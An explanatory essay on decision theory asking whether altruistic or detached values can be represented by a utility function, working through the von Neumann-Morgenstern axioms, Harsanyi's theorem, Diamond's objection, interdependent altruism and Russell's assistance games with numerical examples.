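# Can altruistic or detached values be represented by a utility function?

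## What a utility function is, and why selfless values seem to resist one

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that whenever an agent prefers one outcome to another, the preferred outcome gets the higher number. An agent here is anything that chooses, whether a person or a program. Economists use utility functions to model consumers, philosophers use them to work out what consistent choice requires, and much theoretical writing about artificial intelligence starts by assuming an agent that has one and maximises it. People who live for others seem to fit this picture badly, and people who have let go of desire, as Buddhist and Stoic teachers recommend, seem to fit it even worse.

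The hardest case is the Buddhist bodhisattva, who is devoted to the awakening of all beings. If awakening means the end of desire, an artificial bodhisattva would have to be a program that has no desires, yet whose only motivation is the awakening of everyone.

One possible reply is that working for everyone's enlightenment means preferring some states of the world to others, so the bodhisattva must have a utility function and, apparently, a desire. This reply relies on a theorem from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), in which von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences are consistent in certain ways behaves as if maximising expected utility. How much of the reply holds depends on the theorem's conditions and on what "utility" means, since the word has been used in several different senses.

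### Preferences, gambles and the theorem

Preference is a comparative attitude. An agent prefers A to B when it takes A to be more desirable or more choice-worthy, and is indifferent when it takes them to be equally so. If an agent can order a finite list of outcomes, with ties allowed, then the outcomes can be assigned numbers that respect the order. But these numbers carry very little information, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows. An even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 has an average of 3, while an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5 has an average of 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second gamble now has the higher average.

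To get numbers whose averages mean something, one has to ask the agent about gambles. A gamble (the literature also has "lottery" and "prospect") is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem puts four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences among gambles:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
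- Transitivity: if the agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then it finds C at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, there is some probability at which the agent is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble on A and C.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged.

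Each of these axioms is open to dispute. Completeness requires an agent to be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty, and one can reasonably doubt that every agent must be able to do this. Continuity implies that some chance of death is small enough to accept for ten dollars. Many people recoil from that idea, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would risk crossing a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

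Independence has the best-known counterexample, which the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. In one version, people choose twice between two options in a draw from a hundred numbered tickets. In the first choice, one option pays 2,400 dollars on every ticket, and the other pays 2,500 on 33 tickets, 2,400 on 66, and nothing on the last one. The second choice is the same except that those 66 tickets pay nothing under either option. Many people take the sure 2,400 in the first choice and try for the 2,500 in the second. But in each choice the 66 tickets pay the same under both options, so by independence they shouldn't affect which option people prefer. The people in this example are choosing only for their own gain, so concern for others can't be the only thing that makes human preferences hard to fit to the axioms.

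The theorem itself is an if-and-only-if. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms exactly when there is a function $u$ from outcomes to numbers such that the agent ranks every gamble by its expected utility,

$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k \, u(O_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that gamble $L$ gives to outcome $O_k$. In words: multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up. A function that does this is an expected-utility representation of the agent.

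An example shows where the numbers come from. Suppose a health worker with a limited supply of vaccine wants nothing for herself and prefers that more children get it rather than fewer. There are three possible outcomes: no child gets the vaccine, the 300 children of the near village get it, or all 500 children of the near and far villages get it. We offer her a choice between the near village for certain and a gamble that yields either the best outcome (both villages) or the worst (nobody), and ask what chance of the best outcome would make her indifferent. Suppose she answers three quarters. If we set the utility of the worst outcome at 0 and that of the best at 1, the near village has a utility of 3/4, because $\frac{3}{4}\cdot 1 + \frac{1}{4}\cdot 0 = \frac{3}{4}$.

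That one answer determines choices she has not yet faced. Suppose a plan has a 50 per cent chance of reaching both villages, a 30 per cent chance of reaching only the near one, and a 20 per cent chance of reaching nobody. Its expected utility is $0.5 \cdot 1 + 0.3 \cdot 0.75 + 0.2 \cdot 0 = 0.725$, which is less than 0.75, so she will choose the certainty of reaching only the near village.

The reason shows in miniature how the theorem is proved. She is indifferent between the near village and a three-quarters chance of both, so by independence, replacing the near village with that chance inside the plan doesn't change how she ranks the plan. The plan then gives a 72.5 per cent chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, which is less than the 75 per cent chance of the best outcome that the near village for certain is worth. Continuity guarantees that every outcome has an equivalent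 chance of this kind, and completeness and transitivity guarantee that the results form a single order.

The numbers 0 and 1 were arbitrary. If we multiply each utility by 4 and add 1, the three outcomes score 1, 4 and 5. The plan then scores 3.9 and the near village 4, so her choice is the same. Multiplying by a positive constant and adding any constant always gives an equally good representation, and no other kind of rescaling does. The zero point and the size of the unit therefore have no meaning, much as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the ratios between differences do. On either scale, the step from nobody to the near village is three times the step from the near village to both. Since each person's scale is arbitrary, a utility of 0.75 for her and a utility of 0.75 for a colleague are not the same amount of anything. Comparing the two requires a further assumption that the theorem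 does not supply.

### Felt satisfaction, a person's good, and a record of preferences

The health worker has a utility function, but this does not mean that she acts for her own satisfaction. The history of the word "utility" makes the two ideas easy to confuse. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, used it to mean the property in an object "whereby it tends to produce benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness", a definition that Broome (1991), in *Utility*, traces from the plain English sense of usefulness. Bentham and his successors John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick treated utility as a measure of pleasure or happiness. In this sense, someone who maximises her own utility seeks her own enjoyment.

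Economists then gave "utility" a technical definition that doesn't mention pleasure. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome explains that one thing has greater utility than another for a person if and only if she prefers it. She therefore maximises utility by definition, whatever she prefers and for whatever reason. But economists also used the word for a person's good or wellbeing, especially when adding up "utilities" to judge how well a society is doing. Broome thinks this double usage has done real damage and that moral philosophers, who have recently adopted it, should drop it.

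The three senses can differ in the health worker's case. The representation gives the highest number to the outcome in which she reaches both villages. She might catch a fever on the far road in that outcome, which would make it the worst of the three outcomes for her own good. She might also die before she hears that the vaccine worked, and then she would feel no satisfaction. Neither possibility changes the numbers, because they were calculated only from her ranking of gambles.

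The figures also don't measure the good she does for others. The plan she turned down would have reached 340 children on average, compared with 300 for the plan she chose. Her utilities combine how she weighs the children with how she feels about the risk of reaching none, and the theorem gives no way to separate the two.

Broome quotes a more general version of this point, which the economist Kenneth Arrow made in 1951. One could replace von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale with its square, and then describe the agent as maximising the expected value of the square root. The health worker's squared scale runs 0, 9/16, 1, and taking square roots before averaging leaves every choice unchanged. The original scale is more convenient because it makes the rule of choice a simple average, but Arrow saw no ethical significance in it.

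John Harsanyi, an economist whose work on social ethics relies heavily on these functions, disagreed. He held that they express the subjective importance people attach to their needs and interests. Broome thinks the word "utility" misled him. If expected utility measured a person's good, an even chance of two units of benefit or none would be as good for her as one unit for certain. That is a substantive claim about the badness of risk, and it doesn't follow from a definition. Broome allows that Harsanyi's work contains a much better argument for linking utility to good than the one Harsanyi relied on. So the link might still hold, but it would need premises about value that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms don't contain.

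This is enough to answer the question of selfishness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the examples of someone who would rather give money to charity than spend it on lavish dinners, and of a parent who would rather die than let his child die. An expected-utility function can represent both preferences as readily as a taste for dinners. People often think otherwise, probably because economic models so often assume selfish preferences. "She maximises expected utility" means that her choices among gambles are consistent in a particular way, whomever she is trying to benefit.

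The quick reply about the bodhisattva shows only that if the bodhisattva's preferences satisfy the four axioms, an observer can describe them with a utility function. That condition may not hold, since a being without desires might well fail completeness. Even if it does hold, the description need not correspond to anything inside the bodhisattva, such as a craving or a table of numbers. Several philosophers have objected that an agent who can be represented by a probability and a utility function does not thereby have them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on expected utility, the same agent can also be represented as someone with incoherent beliefs who fails to maximise expected utility. The function might even be too complex for the agent to store.

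### Representation, stability and intelligence

Whether a utility function can represent selfless or detached values therefore depends on whether those values satisfy the axioms, which must be checked separately for each kind of value. An altruist who cares how fairly a lottery treats people may violate independence. Someone who holds all desires loosely may violate completeness, depending on what holding them loosely means.

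A utility function describes an agent's current preferences, but not whether the agent would keep them if it could rewrite them. A program might be able to rewrite its preferences, and some contemplatives have spent their lives trying to rewrite theirs. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives a general reason to expect an agent to keep its final goals, the things it values for their own sake. The agent is more likely to achieve these goals if it still has them later. This applies to compassion as much as to greed, though an agent whose goal is to become less attached to its goals is a special case.

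According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, intelligence pushes an agent neither towards selfless values nor away from them. He writes that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go together with nearly any final goal. His examples are deliberately pointless goals that a superintelligent system might have, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay or making paperclips, but the thesis applies equally to selfless goals. If the thesis is true, a bodhisattva could be brilliant or dim, as could a paperclip maker, so nobody can infer an agent's kindness from its intelligence.

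By "intelligence", Bostrom means instrumental reasoning, "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". It does not include wisdom or a grasp of what is worth wanting. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way but is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. Parfit argues that such a man is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man could still be excellent at planning, which is all the thesis requires. Anyone who holds that deep understanding dissolves selfishness, as many Buddhists do, may mean something richer by understanding than Bostrom means by intelligence, and if so the two views need not conflict.

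Bostrom notes some limits to his thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory for very complex goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns which agents are possible, not how easy they would be to build. Bostrom also allows for systems so alien that nothing in them clearly corresponds to human beliefs and desires. He argues that the thesis would still cover them if such a system could be built to pursue any given final goal. On that reading, a being without desires in the human sense could still have the enlightenment of all as its final goal.

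## Theorems about agents who care for others

The simplest selfless agent judges outcomes only by how they turn out for other people. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if such an agent's preferences among gambles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and if she is indifferent whenever everyone concerned is indifferent, then her utility function is a weighted sum of their utility functions. Altruism of this kind therefore has an expected-utility representation, and the theorem determines its form except for the weights.

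### Harsanyi's theorem

Economists often read the theorem as a result about societies. But Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, explains in a note that by "social" preferences he always means one individual's value judgments about social welfare. We can call this individual the observer. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Each of the $n$ people has preferences among gambles that satisfy the axioms, so each has an expected-utility representation $u_i$.
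- The observer's preferences satisfy the axioms too, with a representation $W$.
- If all $n$ people are indifferent between two gambles, so is the observer. This is a form of the Pareto condition, which ties the observer's ranking to cases where people agree.

It follows that there are numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and $b$ such that, for every outcome $x$,

$$W(x) = a_1 u_1(x) + a_2 u_2(x) + \dots + a_n u_n(x) + b.$$

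Under these assumptions, the observer could still be unkind to some people, because their weights could be negative and she would then count their gains as losses. Harsanyi noted that ruling this out takes one more postulate. In the modern statement in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (Hosoya, 2023), the weights can all be positive exactly when the observer also prefers one gamble to another whenever at least one person does and nobody has the opposite preference.

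The proof is easiest to follow in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025), where an observer shares out fruit between Ann and Bob. Both like bananas best and coconuts least, and each cares only about their own fruit. Suppose Ann is indifferent between an apple and a 60 per cent chance of a banana with a coconut otherwise. On a scale where a coconut has utility 0 and a banana has utility 1, an apple then has utility 0.6 for her. Suppose Bob is indifferent between a strawberry and a 50 per cent chance of a banana with a coconut otherwise, so a strawberry has utility 0.5 for him. The observer has her own scale, on which the outcome where both get coconuts has utility 0 and the outcome where both get bananas has utility 1. The proof works out what utility she must assign to the outcome where Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry.

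Consider two ways of tossing a coin. In the shared toss, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the split toss, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple either way, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry either way. Both are indifferent between the tosses, so by the Pareto condition the observer is indifferent as well. Since she ranks gambles by expected utility,

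$$\tfrac12 W(\text{apple, strawberry}) + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = \tfrac12 W(\text{apple, coconut}) + \tfrac12 W(\text{coconut, strawberry}).$$

Doubling both sides shows that the value of the pair is the value of Ann's part plus the value of Bob's part, which is why the theorem involves addition.

The parts still have to be connected to Ann's and Bob's own preferences. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a 60 per cent chance of a banana. If Bob gets a coconut either way, he is indifferent too, so by the Pareto condition the observer is also indifferent, and $W(\text{apple, coconut})$ is 0.6 times $W(\text{banana, coconut})$. Similarly, $W(\text{coconut, strawberry})$ is 0.5 times $W(\text{coconut, banana})$. If $W(\text{banana, coconut})$ is 0.4 and $W(\text{coconut, banana})$ is 0.6, adding the parts gives $W(\text{apple, strawberry}) = 0.6 \cdot 0.4 + 0.5 \cdot 0.6 = 0.54$.

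The argument requires only that the weights 0.4 and 0.6 add up to 1. They represent how the observer compares a benefit to Ann with a benefit to Bob, and another observer could satisfy every assumption with 0.9 and 0.1. The theorem therefore covers an altruist who strongly favors one person as well as an impartial one.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe the standard objection, which is that the numbers she adds up might have nothing to do with people's wellbeing. Hosoya approaches this by comparing von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities with a kind named after Franz Alt, which represents judgments about which of two improvements is greater and makes no use of gambles. A separate theorem derives a weighted sum of Alt's utilities. Hosoya proves that in any society where both theorems apply (along with some technical conditions), the two kinds of utility must coincide for every individual.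 He concludes that one of Harsanyi's axioms is much stronger than it seems, because someone's attitude to risk and the strength of their wants look like unrelated things.

After the shared toss, Ann and Bob either both have something they like or both have coconuts. After the split toss, one of them always has a coconut and the other a treat. An observer who dislikes inequality has a reason to prefer the shared toss, but the Pareto condition rules out this preference.

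Yet her preferences can satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Suppose she adds up the two utilities and subtracts a quarter of the gap between them. Two bananas then score 2, one banana and one coconut 0.75, and two coconuts 0. The shared toss has an expected utility of 1 and the split toss 0.75. So an expected-utility function can represent a concern for equal outcomes, though it won't be Harsanyi's sum.

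The theorem also requires everyone to use the same probabilities. Suppose Ann thinks rain is 90 per cent likely and Bob thinks it is 10 per cent likely. Ann can bet on rain and Bob against it, with the winner gaining 1 unit of utility and the loser losing 2. Ann's expected gain is $0.9 \cdot 1 - 0.1 \cdot 2 = 0.7$, and Bob's is the same by his probabilities. Both want the bet, so an observer who always follows unanimous preferences must favour it. But if she gives their utilities equal weight, the bet lowers the total by 1 whether or not it rains.

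Mongin and Pivato (2018) describe the general problem that an observer can apply the Pareto condition both before and after the uncertainty resolves when the probabilities are given, but not when people have to form their own. An altruist who serves people with different beliefs has to decide whether to defer to their beliefs as well as their wants.

### Self-regarding and other-regarding utility

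Ann and Bob cared only about their own fruit, but the people an altruist helps are often altruists themselves. Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, begins with a wealthy person who might vote for a tax that will cost her money because she thinks it is fair. Is she better off if it passes? Mori asks when we can separate what a person wants for herself from what she wants for others.

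In his model, an outcome $x$ lists what happens to each person, so that $x_i$ is what happens to person $i$ and $x_{-i}$ is what happens to everyone else. Person $i$ satisfies a condition called mutual independence if she is indifferent between any two gambles that give the same probabilities to her own outcomes and the same probabilities to the outcomes of the others. She doesn't mind, in other words, how her own luck goes together with theirs. The mathematician Peter Fishburn proved in 1965 that for someone with an expected-utility representation, this condition holds exactly when the utility function splits into two parts:

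$$u_i(x) = u_{i,i}(x_i) + u_{i,-i}(x_{-i}).$$

Mori reads the first term as person $i$'s self-regarding utility and the second as her other-regarding utility.

The health worker with the vaccine can show why the split works. Suppose that she does care a little about her own health, and that she has an even chance of reaching the far village and an even chance of catching a fever. In one gamble, she catches the fever exactly when she reaches the village. In another, she catches it exactly when she fails to get there. If she is indifferent between these gambles, then

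$$u(\text{fever, reached}) + u(\text{well, not reached}) = u(\text{fever, not reached}) + u(\text{well, reached}),$$

and rearranging the terms shows that a fever costs her the same amount of utility whether or not the children get their vaccine. We can therefore write down the cost of the fever once, in a column of its own, and put the children in another.

But she might not be indifferent. She might think a fever well worth it if the children got the vaccine, and hard to bear if they didn't. Her preferences could still satisfy all four axioms, and she would still have a utility function, but nobody could divide it into a selfish part and an altruistic part. Many kinds of devotion are probably like this, since how a person feels about making a sacrifice often depends on what it achieves. Mori gives a more ordinary exception, in which a student's preferences among schools may depend on who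 else will attend them.

Mori then adds a condition on the observer that he calls individual sovereignty. If two gambles differ only in what happens to one person, the observer must rank them as that person does. A rule that makes people wear seatbelts for their own safety breaks this condition when they would rather take the risk. His main theorem is that if everyone satisfies mutual independence and the observer has an expected-utility representation, she respects sovereignty if and only if her utility function is a weighted sum, with positive weights, of people's self-regarding utilities alone. What people want for each other can affect only the weights.

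One reason to leave concern for others out of the calculation is the danger of counting the same benefit twice. *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (Bergstrom, 2004) illustrates this with a couple, Alice and Bob, who are thinking of renting a larger flat with a study for her and a lounge for him. It would cost them 250 dollars a month more. Each would pay 100 dollars for their own room and, out of affection, 50 dollars for the other to have theirs. These amounts total 300 dollars, which is more than the extra rent. But if they split the extra rent equally, each pays 125 dollars for a room worth 100 to them, and each is also sorry to see the other lose money. The total is misleading because it includes their pleasure in each other's rooms but leaves out their regret at each other's bills.

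That argument supports careful accounting, but it doesn't show that an observer should always ignore what people want for others. Bergstrom himself points out that a test based only on private benefits will sometimes reject changes that everyone would welcome, since people may accept a loss to help someone they love.

Mori's own way of setting the weights has this consequence. He derives it from further axioms. The main one is that when only some people have anything at stake, the observer should consider only how everyone feels about those people. If there are at least three people and each cares at least a little about everyone, each person's weight must then be the geometric mean of the weights that everybody gives that person. The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. The table uses the numbers from one of his examples, with names added.

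| Whose preferences | Weight on Ann | Weight on Bob | Weight on Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | 1 | 1 | 1/8 |
| Cleo | 1 | 1/8 | 1 |
| The observer (geometric means) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A plan might lower Ann's self-regarding utility by 8.5 units and raise Bob's and Cleo's by 8 units each. Ann favours it, because $-8.5 + 8 + 8 = 7.5$. Bob favours it too, because $-8.5 + 8 + 1 = 0.5$, and so does Cleo, whose total is the same as Bob's. The observer's total is $-8.5 + 4 + 4 = -0.5$, so she rejects the plan even though all three favour it.

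Harsanyi's observer could not do that, because she adopts any preference that everyone shares. But her approach has its own difficulty. Mori cites Eden and Piacquadio (2026), who find that if the observer's ranking rises with everyone's total utility, it depends almost entirely on people's concerns for others and hardly at all on what they want for themselves. Someone who wants to benefit altruists must therefore choose between giving them what they want overall and giving them what they want for themselves. Either choice gives a valid utility function.

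### Diamond's coin toss

The economist Peter Diamond replied to Harsanyi in 1967 with an example in which an altruist's preferences have no expected-utility representation. In a version that uses medicine instead of Diamond's numbers, Ann and Bob equally need a single dose that can't be divided. The altruist doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either of them, because a toss gives both a fair chance.

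Write $A$ for "Ann gets the dose" and $B$ for "Bob gets the dose". The conflict with independence takes four steps:

1. The observer is indifferent between $A$ and $B$.
2. By independence, she stays indifferent if we mix each of them half and half with $A$. So she is indifferent between $\frac12 A + \frac12 A$ and $\frac12 B + \frac12 A$.
3. The mixture $\frac12 A + \frac12 A$ is just Ann getting the dose for certain, and $\frac12 B + \frac12 A$ is the coin toss.
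4. She must therefore be indifferent between giving Ann the dose and tossing the coin. But she prefers the toss.

We can show the same thing more quickly with utilities. If $A$ and $B$ both have utility $k$, the toss has an expected utility of $\frac12 k + \frac12 k = k$. An average can't be higher than all the values averaged, so the toss can't rank above both $A$ and $B$, whatever utilities we choose.

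Diamond objects to the independence axiom, not the Pareto condition, which doesn't apply here because Ann would rather have the dose for certain and Bob would rather have the toss. Harsanyi himself had called the corresponding postulate in his 1955 paper the decisive one for getting utilities whose averages are meaningful. Diamond was willing to accept the axiom for someone choosing on their own behalf, who might reasonably care only about the outcome, but he thought someone choosing for others could also care about how the choice was made.

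This observer might rank gambles by multiplying Ann's chance of the dose by Bob's. Giving it to Ann scores $1 \cdot 0 = 0$, a lottery that favours Ann by 60 to 40 scores 0.24, and the fair toss scores 0.25. That ranking is complete, transitive and continuous. Epstein and Segal worked out a theory of rankings of roughly this type in 1992, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list them with Diamond among those who question independence. The observer has a utility function in the thin sense of numbers for outcomes, with $A$ and $B$ equal, but no such function ranks her gambles by its probability-weighted average.

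Harsanyi replied to Diamond in a 1975 paper, arguing that welfare economists have no "special exemption" from the usual standards of rational choice. If anything, he argued, people who act on behalf of others should meet higher standards of rationality than in their private affairs. This argument has some force against an official who chooses carelessly with other people's lives. But as a reply to Diamond, it is circular, because Harsanyi takes for granted that independence is a standard of rationality for such choices, which Diamond denies.

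A better argument for Harsanyi's side concerns what the observer does after the coin has landed. In 1989 the economist Mark Machina described a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child outright. She tosses it and Abigail wins. Benjamin then reminds his mother that she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. If her preferences concern only who gets the treat and with what probability, he has a point, and the loser of every later toss will have the same one, so she would never hand over the treat.

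Any sensible mother will tell Benjamin that he has had his chance. Machina thinks her answer is right and consistent, because what she wants now depends on the risks the children have already run. A theory on which those risks stop mattering once the coin lands misdescribes her preferences. On his view, she can give up the independence axiom and still carry out her plan.

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome draws a different lesson from the same kind of case. He argues that unfairness is part of the outcome. "Abigail gets the treat because her mother handed it to her" and "Abigail gets the treat because she won a fair toss" are then different outcomes and can have different utilities, say 0.8 and 1. If the numbers for Benjamin are the same, the toss has an expected utility of 1, and handing the treat to either child has 0.8. The mother's preference for the toss is consistent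 with independence, because the toss is not a mixture of the outcomes she could bring about by handing over the treat. Once Abigail has won, the mother has no reason to toss again, since a second toss would be unfair to Abigail.

Broome also treats unfairness as a harm to the person who suffers it. If Benjamin is worse off for having had no chance, that harm counts towards his own welfare, and Harsanyi's sum can include it. But adding features to outcomes can explain away almost any violation of the axioms, unless something limits which features may count. The feature added here is at least one the mother herself would mention.

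Machina's mother and Broome's mother behave identically, tossing the coin once and sticking to the result. Whether the mother's fairness fits an expected-utility representation therefore depends on how finely we describe the outcomes, and we can't tell from her behaviour with one treat and one coin which description to use.

### Wanting what others want

So far the observer has cared about people who want things for themselves. If people care about each other's satisfaction, their utilities depend on each other. Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, give the example of two altruists who go out to dinner. Each is glad that the other enjoys the meal and glad of anything else that pleases the other, including the other's gladness for them.

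For two people, the simplest version of this is a pair of equations:

$$U_1 = v_1 + aU_2, \qquad U_2 = v_2 + bU_1.$$

Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ stand for how well the outcome meets each person's own concerns, such as the food, and $U_1$ and $U_2$ stand for their utilities once they have taken each other into account. The numbers $a$ and $b$ measure how much each cares about the other. Substituting one equation into the other gives

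$$U_1 = \frac{v_1 + a v_2}{1 - ab}, \qquad U_2 = \frac{v_2 + b v_1}{1 - ab},$$

as long as $ab$ is not 1. If $v_1 = 2$, $v_2 = 4$ and $a = b = 0.5$, then $U_1 = 4/0.75 \approx 5.33$ and $U_2 = 5/0.75 \approx 6.67$.

We can also reach these numbers by repeatedly updating each person's utility in response to the other's. The meal alone gives 2 and 4. Adding half of the other person's latest figure to each person's meal value gives 4 and 5, then 4.5 and 6, then 5 and 6.25, then about 5.13 and 6.5. The steps shrink as the figures approach 5.33 and 6.67.

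Dividing by $1 - ab$ in the formula for $U_1$ changes the scale but not the preferences, so person 1 ranks outcomes by $v_1 + av_2$. She makes the same choices as someone who gives weight $a$ to the other person's own concerns and ignores how each person's utility feeds back into the other's. With more people, caring about one person can mean indirectly caring about another. If Ann gives a weight of one half to Bob's utility and Bob gives one half to Cleo's, then Ann ends up giving one quarter to Cleo's own concerns, even if she gives no direct weight to Cleo's utility.

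Now suppose that neither person has any concerns of their own, so that $v_1$ and $v_2$ are 0 for every outcome. If $ab$ is below 1, the only solution is $U_1 = U_2 = 0$ for every outcome. Each person wants only what the other wants, so both are indifferent to everything. For example, if two such people went to a restaurant and each wanted to order what the other would like, neither would have a reason to choose one dish over another.

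When each agent cares about the other's utility exactly as much as about their own concerns, $a = b = 1$ and the system has no unique solution. If $v_1 = v_2 = 0$, both equations reduce to $U_1 = U_2$, so any shared value is a solution. If $v_1 = v_2 = 1$, the equations become $U_1 = 1 + U_2$ and $U_2 = 1 + U_1$, which cannot both hold. In *Games of Love and Hate*, Ray and Vohra (2020) take this second case from the economist David Pearce.

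With stronger concern, such as $a = b = 2$, the algebra does give a single answer, $U_1 = -(v_1 + 2v_2)/3$, but it has the wrong sign. It implies that two people who enjoy their food and adore each other are better off when the food is bad. If person 1's meal gets worse by 1 unit, person 2 loses 2, person 1 then loses another 4, and so on. These echoes keep growing, so the process never settles, even though the formula gives a number for it.

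The general condition is the subject of Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*. He asks when utilities that depend on each other determine unique utilities over who gets what, and he finds the answer in the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices. For the additive equations here, put everyone's concern for everyone else in a table, with $a_{ij}$ for how much person $i$ cares about person $j$'s utility. The system behaves well if we can find a positive number $d_i$ for each person such that

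$$d_i > \sum_{j \neq i} a_{ij} d_j \quad \text{for every } i.$$

If all the $d_i$ are 1, this means that each person's concerns for others add up to less than 1. For two people, suitable numbers exist exactly when $ab < 1$, the limit found above. Bergstrom extends the theory to infinitely many people, so it can cover generations that care about their parents and children.

The condition becomes stricter as each person cares about more people. In a community of 101 people who all care equally about each other, the weight each gives to every other person's utility must be below 0.01. This limit comes from putting other people's utilities on the right-hand side of the equations, not from universal compassion itself. If each person instead weighs everyone's own concerns, the $v$'s, equally with her own, then each has the utility function $v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_{101}$. That function is Harsanyi's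 sum with equal weights, and it isn't circular because it is not defined in terms of anyone else's utility.

Decision theorists disagree about whether a model of altruism should count only other people's own concerns or also their care for others. Simon and colleagues report that Bell and Keeney (2009) wanted to count only people's own concerns, to avoid double counting and endless comparisons. Simon and colleagues think it is truer to altruism to count everything that matters to the other person, including their care for others. They prove that the circles that arise when people care about each other can be resolved in most cases. Their results cover rankings of outcomes without risk, but they expect the approach to extend to gambles. Bergstrom (2004) reports that if the circles can be resolved, the result can, under reasonable conditions, be rewritten in terms of people's own concerns.

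Ray and Vohra study games in which players care about others only through their utilities, so each player's payoff depends on her own action and the others' payoffs. They assume that these payoff equations always have a unique, stable solution and that payoffs respond continuously to each other. They prove that if no player can gain by changing her own action alone, then no other combination of actions would be better for someone and worse for nobody. This holds even if the players hate each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Such a game can't come from a system that meets these assumptions, because its players affect each other directly through their actions.

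These results show that "I want whatever you want" doesn't specify a preference unless someone in the group wants something other than for the others to get what they want. They don't show that selfless people lack utility functions. A community of bodhisattvas would avoid the problem, because they want a definite thing for others, awakening, and because beings who suffer have concerns of their own.

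### A machine whose only goal is what a person wants

Deference causes no trouble if it goes only one way. Suppose a machine has no concerns of its own and wants exactly what its owner wants, while she has ordinary concerns and doesn't care about the machine. In the equations above, the machine has $v_1 = 0$ and $a = 1$, and the owner has $b = 0$. Then $ab = 0$, and the machine's utility is $v_2$, the same as the owner's. If two such machines were told to serve each other, the equations wouldn't determine what either wants, as in the restaurant example.

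The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes building machines on this pattern in *Human Compatible* (2019). The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from what people do. Russell describes it as purely altruistic because it places no intrinsic value on its own existence. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, provides the formal model. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. Researchers now call such games assistance games.

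Let $h$ range over the machine's hypotheses about what the owner wants, with $P(h)$ for the probability of each and $u_h$ for the utility function she would have if it were true. The expected utility of an action $c$ is then an average over the hypotheses, and within each of them over the possible outcomes $o$:

$$EU(c) = \sum_h P(h) \sum_o P(o \mid c, h)\, u_h(o).$$

Suppose a household robot finds a box of old letters. It assigns a 60 per cent probability to the owner wanting them gone, in which case throwing them out is worth 10, and a 40 per cent probability to her treasuring them, in which case throwing them out is worth −20. Throwing them out has an expected utility of $0.6 \cdot 10 - 0.4 \cdot 20 = -2$, and leaving them alone has 0. If the interruption lowers utility by 1 and she answers truthfully, asking her has an expected utility of $0.6 \cdot 10 + 0.4 \cdot 0 - 1 = 5$, so the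 robot should ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same tendency in their games, where the best joint strategies can include a person who teaches and a robot that actively tries to learn.

Formally, this robot is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. Each outcome is a pair, made up of what happens and what the owner turns out to want, and the robot's utility function assigns $u_h(o)$ to each pair. Learning that she treasures the letters changes the robot's plans but not its goal, which is to do what she wants.

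The formula depends on an unstated assumption about scales. Suppose we halve the numbers for the hypothesis that she treasures the letters, so that throwing them out is worth −10. By the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, the new numbers describe the same preferences. But throwing out the letters now has an expected utility of $6 - 4 = 2$, so a robot that can't ask will throw them out. Whoever designs the robot has to decide how much the wants of the possible owner who treasures the letters count against the wants of the possible owner who doesn't, much as Harsanyi's observer had to weigh Ann's wants against Bob's.

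It is also somewhat unclear which of a person's preferences a selfless agent should serve. Harsanyi suggested in 1955 that readers who find consumers too irrational could take his theorem to be about "true" preferences, the ones people would show with full information and careful reasoning. A robot that serves these preferences may have to keep letters that its owner asks it to burn, if the owner would want them kept after learning more and reasoning carefully.

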